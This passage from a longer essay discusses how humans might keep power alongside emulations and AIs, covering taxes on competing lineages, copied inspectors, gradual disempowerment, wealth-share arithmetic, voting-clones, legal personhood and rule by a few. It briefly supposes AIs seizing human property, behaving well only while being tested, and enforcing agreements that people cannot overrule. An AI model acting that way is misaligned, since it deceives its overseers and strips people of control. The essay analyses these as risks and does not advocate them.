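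A singleton could use taxes and subsidies. In the earlier example, the lineage without hobbies grew 5% more per round than the others, so a levy of just under 5% on its resources would cancel the advantage. The lawyers who paint would keep their share of the population without anyone having to delete those who don't. But the levy would have to apply everywhere, because a single country that refused to collect it could fill up with tireless workers and eventually overwhelm the rest. Minds that valued leisure would also have to create the singleton early, while they still had the power to do so.

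Coordination should be easiest where competition hurts everyone. Carlsmith's example is an arms race, which both sides would gladly end if each could trust the other. He is optimistic about such agreements, but locusts would refuse them because they like the race. Other minds would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or keep them too weak to matter.

Shulman thinks superorganisms could help enforce such rules. Two hostile states could form joint inspection teams from copies of both sides' most trusted people. The teams would run inside a program whose code everybody could read, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide secret messages in them. Both sides would also regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier saved version, so they could not carry secrets home.

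These methods would give a government extraordinary power. Shulman suggests, without a precise calculation, that there might be one such inspector for every other resident. The inspectors could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but they could also maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, so in Shulman's view they reduce the danger from unrestrained competition and increase the danger of a world ruled by bad values. He suggests that people might do best to choose and test the earliest emulations carefully for benevolence, before competition has shaped them.

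Hanson is sceptical of protecting shared values from dangerous competition, a wish he traces to the outlook of small forager bands. That origin may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A more serious objection, which Carlsmith shares, is that rulers may be incompetent or cruel. Carlsmith also worries about stagnation and about a uniform culture with no room to experiment. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts.

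Much would depend on whether people could correct the restraint later. Governments have often grown less cruel because officials changed their minds, or because younger ones replaced them. If a regime reset its police to the same saved state every night, neither could happen.

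## Whether property, votes and law could keep people in power, and how many people

People who could not compete as workers might still hold power as owners and voters. A retired teacher earns no wage, but she may own shares, vote and take the council to court. People might keep such powers even if software AIs, or many copies of a few emulations, did nearly all the work.

### Owning things other than AIs

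Hanson thinks property could be enough for people to do well. In Quillette, he divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. As AIs become more valuable, the first two groups should grow richer relative to the third, which today includes almost everybody. If the change came suddenly, most people would lose their wages and much of their wealth, and many might starve. He proposes insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. Assets from around the world would back the policies, because the new economy might be concentrated in a few countries, leaving the others little to tax.

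Hanson also considers what people would lose if AIs won their freedom. The AIs' wages, like those of the emulated lawyers, should fall to roughly what they cost to run. If an AI earns $2.05 an hour and costs $2 to run, its owner gives up five cents an hour by freeing it. Hanson concludes that owning other assets "seems enough for humans to do well".

Hanson accepts that people might live comfortably without running civilisation. AIs could gradually acquire a larger share of wealth if they were more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. AIs that managed companies might also keep some of the profit, as human managers do when shareholders cannot see what they are doing.

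Ownership also helps only while somebody enforces it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that capable AIs might ignore human property rights, seize all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, including zero. The paper's analysis of taxes and benefits assumes this does not happen. Speed adds to the danger. Caplan argued this about emulations, and Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about wars, revolutions and confiscations in general. At a thousand times human speed, confiscations that happen once a century would happen roughly every five weeks.

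### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power even if AIs never staged a coup. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run them. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours.

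If AIs did all this work, these reasons would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens, who pay little tax. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AIs to draft laws and explain existing ones. Police AIs might predict a protest and stop it before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. A government could prevent hunger by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them, which would make their political weakness more dangerous.

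The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but some oil states are well governed. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a blogger who thinks the best case resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether a state that didn't need them would stay democratic.

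The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while hospitals and armies still needed human staff, those staff would keep some bargaining power.

In Hanson's scenario the economy runs on the work of emulations, so governments would have good reason to keep them content, but no similar reason to please biological people. He says that emulations would undercut many fears about AI for those who, like him, see them as much more human than other AIs, but this would not reassure someone who thinks humanity requires a human body.

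Another response is that most individuals have little power to lose. A nurse in a safe constituency will probably never decide an election, and her shopping does not affect prices. Bankers influence whether she can afford a house. If AIs took over from bankers and officials, she might hardly notice, and she might benefit greatly from better medicine. The descendants of many aristocrats have lost their ancestors' power but live longer and more comfortably than those ancestors did.

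This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would feel terrible, but it leaves out the power the nurse shares with others. A strike by 100,000 nurses could close hospitals, even though her resignation alone would change nothing. Politicians who can ignore her letter still have to consider the votes of everyone in her position. The dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe protects people who have no influence as individuals, and she would lose that protection along with everyone else if humans were disempowered.

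### How quickly people's share could shrink

Suppose that people own 99% of all wealth, and that it grows by 3% a year. AIs outside anyone's control own the other 1%, which grows by 10% a year. With continuous growth, the two shares are equal when

0.99 × e^(0.03t) = 0.01 × e^(0.10t)

which gives t = ln(99) ÷ 0.07, or about 66 years.

| Years | People's wealth compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
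|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 2.1 times | 95% |
| 50 | 4.5 times | 75% |
| 66 | 7.2 times | 50% |
| 100 | 20 times | 8% |
| 131 | 51 times | 1% |

People are seven times richer when they lose their majority, and about fifty times richer when their share falls to 1%. If the number of people stayed the same, they might experience this as a long economic boom.

The starting share matters much less than the gap between the growth rates. If people began with 99.9%, they would keep their majority for 99 years. If their wealth instead grew by 9% a year, the shares would take about 460 years to become equal, and if both rates were the same, the shares would never change.

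The gap might exist because people spend their money. Suppose that each year all investments return 10%, AIs reinvest everything, and people spend 7% of their wealth. A woman with $1 million spends $70,000 in the first year and about $500,000 in the sixty-sixth. If she instead kept her spending at $70,000 after inflation, her fortune would soon grow almost as fast as the AIs' wealth. If everyone started with $1 million and limited their spending in the same way, people would own about 97% of all wealth after 66 years. But a man who started with $500,000 and needed the same $70,000 a year would run out of money in under thirteen years.

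The example also assumes that the rates stay constant for decades and that nobody taxes the faster-growing wealth. At 10% a year, wealth would grow about 22,000-fold in a century, and shortages of energy or materials might slow it before then. If the two rates became equal after 50 years, people would keep three quarters of the total.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an online essay, compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landowners during the Industrial Revolution. The landowners began with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in some countries peacefully. The best returns came from factories and railways, often in new firms that the landowners did not own. The essay argues that people might similarly fail to buy into the fastest-growing parts of an AI economy, since even today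 nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

The essay adds that owners who lose even 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth will see their share shrink geometrically. The speed of the decline depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If newcomers took 1% of the owners' whole stock every year, the owners' share would halve in 69 years. If all wealth grew by 10% a year and newcomers took only 1% of the new wealth that the owners' capital produced, halving would take almost 700 years. If they took half of that new wealth, it would take about 14 years. According to the essay, incumbents have probably kept less than half of the value in the past, so their share will probably decline rapidly.

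Even a majority shareholder may have little control over a company whose managers understand it far better than she does. A commenter on the essay replies that this problem would disappear if people could build AIs that reliably served them, and compares this to an industrial revolution in which all the aristocrats' managers and workers were devoted to making the aristocrats richer. This seems right, so the value of ownership depends largely on whether people solve the technical problem of giving AIs the goals they intend.

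Another commenter objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. A third replies that we notice the families that kept their money and overlook those that didn't, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Few of the surviving heirs govern anything, whether or not they are still rich on average.

### Who would own people's share

Even if people owned 99% of all wealth, almost everyone could be powerless, because a few people might own nearly all of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an online essay on inequality, explains why ownership might become extremely concentrated. Today, a rich person who builds another factory needs workers to run it, which tends to raise wages and reduce the return on other people's factories. This has limited how far inequality can grow through saving alone. Once robots can do all the work, a new factory no longer needs workers,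 and this limit disappears.

The essay concludes that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, especially those who saved the most. It reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and a modest house is of no use in a robot factory. Private companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, held 19% of US corporate capital when the essay appeared, up from 8% in 2000.

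Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import modern equipment and have underused workers operate it. A country with many young people and little capital could stay far behind indefinitely. According to the essay, a global, steeply progressive tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous.

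Keeping wealth in human hands conflicts with spreading it widely. The people best able to keep pace with AIs are mostly the very rich, who can live on a tiny fraction of their income and reinvest the rest. A tax that paid for everyone's groceries would reduce inequality but might reduce people's total share of wealth, unless it fell on the AIs' wealth too.

### Votes when voters can be copied

In a democracy, a majority with no property can vote to tax the rich. This weakens Hanson's claim that people could safely free their AIs and live on other assets. A freed AI with five cents an hour to spare could buy little land, but if it became a citizen, it could join a billion others in voting to tax the land people live on.

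*Ideas wanted*, a post inviting proposals for democracy among emulations, asks what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. Suppose a town has 50,000 voters and an emulation costs $2 an hour to run. An uploaded candidate could run 50,001 copies of herself for an hour on election day and outvote the whole town for about $100,000.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call such copies "voting-clones". One remedy they suggest is to require anyone who makes copies to share her vote with them. For reproduction more generally, they suggest making creators post a bond large enough to meet the new minds' needs, or issuing a limited number of permits. They test these rules by imagining that people could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably limit how often people used the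 machine, so similar limits on digital minds need not be unfair.

Vote-sharing works best when the copies are new. Ruth's three emulations start with the same memories and opinions, so giving each a third of a vote seems reasonable. After twenty years they may have different jobs, friends and politics, but each still has only a third of her neighbour's voting power because of a decision made before she existed. Permits for copying would let each copy have a full vote, but whoever issued them could choose the electorate.

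Another option is a waiting period before new emulations can vote, since newborn humans also wait many years. The period would have to be measured in calendar time, because an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through eighteen years in less than a week.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This principle makes any special rule for copies harder to defend. In their later propositions, they explain that equal moral status does not always require equal political power. A state might limit the votes of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them, but this would punish the copies for somebody else's crime. Preventing the copying would be fairer, although it would require inspecting private computers.

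Copying would strain welfare payments too. Suppose a country of ten million people pays each of them $20,000 a year, for a total of $200 billion, and an emulation costs $200 a year to run. If every emulation could claim an equal payment and the budget stayed fixed, making more emulations would be worthwhile until there were a billion claimants. Each would then receive $200, which would be enough to run an emulation but too little for a biological citizen to live on.

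Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources and the other 99.99% goes to digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being loses almost nothing by agreeing. Humans might find their share more than 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. To make the arrangement last, people could create a large majority of contented digital minds who wanted to uphold it.

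Bostrom and Shulman also imagine "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Like Shulman's teams of copied inspectors, they could protect a tyrant as well as a human minority. Even if they protected the minority, people would rely on AIs they could no longer overrule to guarantee their wealth. They would have a form of legal protection, but much less power than a majority of votes would give them.

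### Digital minds that want to be free

These problems would be smaller if every digital mind were content to serve, because its owner could use its work without facing another voter or a rival claim to property. But an emulation of an ordinary person would want to choose her job, keep her earnings and avoid being switched off.

Companies might give software AIs similar desires. A lonely man may doubt the affection of a companion who cannot want to leave. A widow who pays for a copy of her husband would find it strange if he were happy to be her property. People who came to believe such minds were conscious might free them for the same reason earlier generations abolished slavery. A court could also apply an existing right to one sympathetic case before any legislature had considered what would happen when a million copies claimed it.

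People could therefore voluntarily give up control to minds that shared their values. Suppose that emulations win a majority and believe, as many people do, that public money should go where it does the most good. If a year's care for one biological patient costs as much as running a thousand emulations, a decent government might gradually stop paying for the patient, even without any hatred of biological people.

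Emulations might choose to support biological humans. Families look after elderly parents without calculating whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and countries spend money on rare animals because people are glad the animals exist. Emulations with biological grandparents would have an unusually strong reason to be generous. Emulations would also be more likely to support everyone on Earth if it took a billionth of their wealth than if it took a tenth.

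The two groups might instead have separate governments, with biological people governing Earth and digital minds governing settlements elsewhere. Each side could admit the other's members as visitors without votes. This would keep copies out of Earth's elections, but it would rely on the much stronger digital side respecting the border. It would also be hard on families, since Ruth's emulation would be a foreigner in the house she remembers buying with her husband.

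### Whether the law would treat an emulation as a person

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons too, so the status does not by itself include a vote. Utah and Idaho have laws that deny AI legal personhood. No court has had to decide whether such a law covers an emulated human, because nobody has made one.

The answer would depend on how a court understood "artificial intelligence". If the term covered any computer system that can reason or converse, it would include an emulation. If it covered only systems that engineers had designed or trained, an emulation's lawyer could argue that the emulation's mind came from a human life and that engineers had only copied it. Even if the ban did not apply, the emulation would still need a law or judgment granting legal personhood.

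Gradual uploading would be an even harder case. Chalmers's patient Dave is plainly a legal person when surgeons replace the first 1% of his brain, and there is no obvious reason for a law about AI to apply to him then. After 100 months, his thinking runs entirely on hardware, but he has stayed with his family and kept paying his mortgage throughout. A court that called him an AI would have to decide when he stopped owning his house. People with edited genes or ordinary implants should not face this problem, because they remain living human beings.

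If people survive uploading, as some people think, a broad ban would take power away from part of humanity. Ruth's heirs could claim her savings while her emulation protested that she was still alive. Legislators could exempt any mind copied from a particular human, but they would have to specify how close the copy must be. Otherwise an AI company might train a model on its founder's emails and claim that the founder had uploaded.

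An emulation without personhood might still act through a company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations run by AIs and owned by humans. If Ruth's daughter owned such a company, Ruth's emulation could manage its money. But the paper notes that an owner will not naturally let an AI use the company's assets for private goals that differ from the owner's. Ruth would depend on her daughter's goodwill, much as married women once depended on their husbands.

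The paper also considers the objection that these corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that some protections will have to be political. This is reasonable, but a company that needs no employees or human managers could become very powerful while its owner did little more than collect dividends.

Leaving the emulation's status unclear would be a poor compromise. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) lists the usual problems with uncertain ownership: people leave property idle, fail to maintain it and cannot borrow against it. For an emulation, poor maintenance could mean that nobody pays for the electricity she needs to stay conscious.

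### Rule by a few people or one person's copies

Suppose these protections work only for a few. In one future, a hundred genetically enhanced people own nearly everything and govern everyone else. In another, five million copies of one man hold every important office. The enhanced rulers have human bodies, so they belong to humanity on both the human-body test and the surviving-person test, while the copies pass only the surviving-person test.

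Either way, it would be misleading to say without qualification that humanity had kept power. When a king rules alone, one of the country's people holds power, but the people do not govern themselves. Similarly, a member of humanity could rule the world while eight billion others were disempowered. The five million copies would not make the government much more representative, at least at first, because they would share one man's memories, loyalties and blind spots.

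*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmos "may feel weird and bad" even if other people live well. One reason is that they would never have to give up power. Past dictators died, and they needed generals and police who might turn on them. A ruler with loyal AIs or copies of himself would need nobody else. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that better technology for coordination could make despots harder to overthrow.

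These rulers might still be preferable to AIs. Their human origin is some evidence that they are conscious and care about somebody. An enhanced ruler might have a sister who asks him to spare her town, and he could enjoy music or be ashamed of a cruel decision. An AI that had learned to imitate such concerns might not have them. If it cared only about computing power, it might take the farmland everyone else needed. A selfish human ruler with a galaxy's wealth could use a tiny fraction of it to make everyone comfortable, and might do so just to be admired.

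The first objection is that the man whose copies fill every office would not be a random member of humanity. He might have won because he was willing to cheat and threaten people when his rivals were not. Human rulers can also want things that an indifferent AI would not, such as revenge or the pleasure of humiliating an enemy. An AI might kill everyone to use their land, whereas a vengeful emperor might keep his enemies alive for centuries to punish them. Developers could also test an AI in millions of situations before giving it authority, and no ambitious politician would submit to that. However, an AI might learn to behave well only while it was being tested.

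Someone who cares about bodies or ancestry will count them in the human rulers' favor, while someone who judges by character will not. Neither has to prefer every human ruler to every AI. A council of ordinary people with slightly better memories seems safer than an AI nobody understands, but copies of the scanned warlord seem worse than the AI that looked after orphans.

The number of rulers also affects whether anyone can correct a mistake. A hundred enhanced people may disagree, and the losing side may seek allies by offering votes to everyone else. Copies of one man have less reason to seek allies while they still think alike. An AI government that people could vote out would leave them with more power than either group of human rulers would, provided the AIs left office when they lost.
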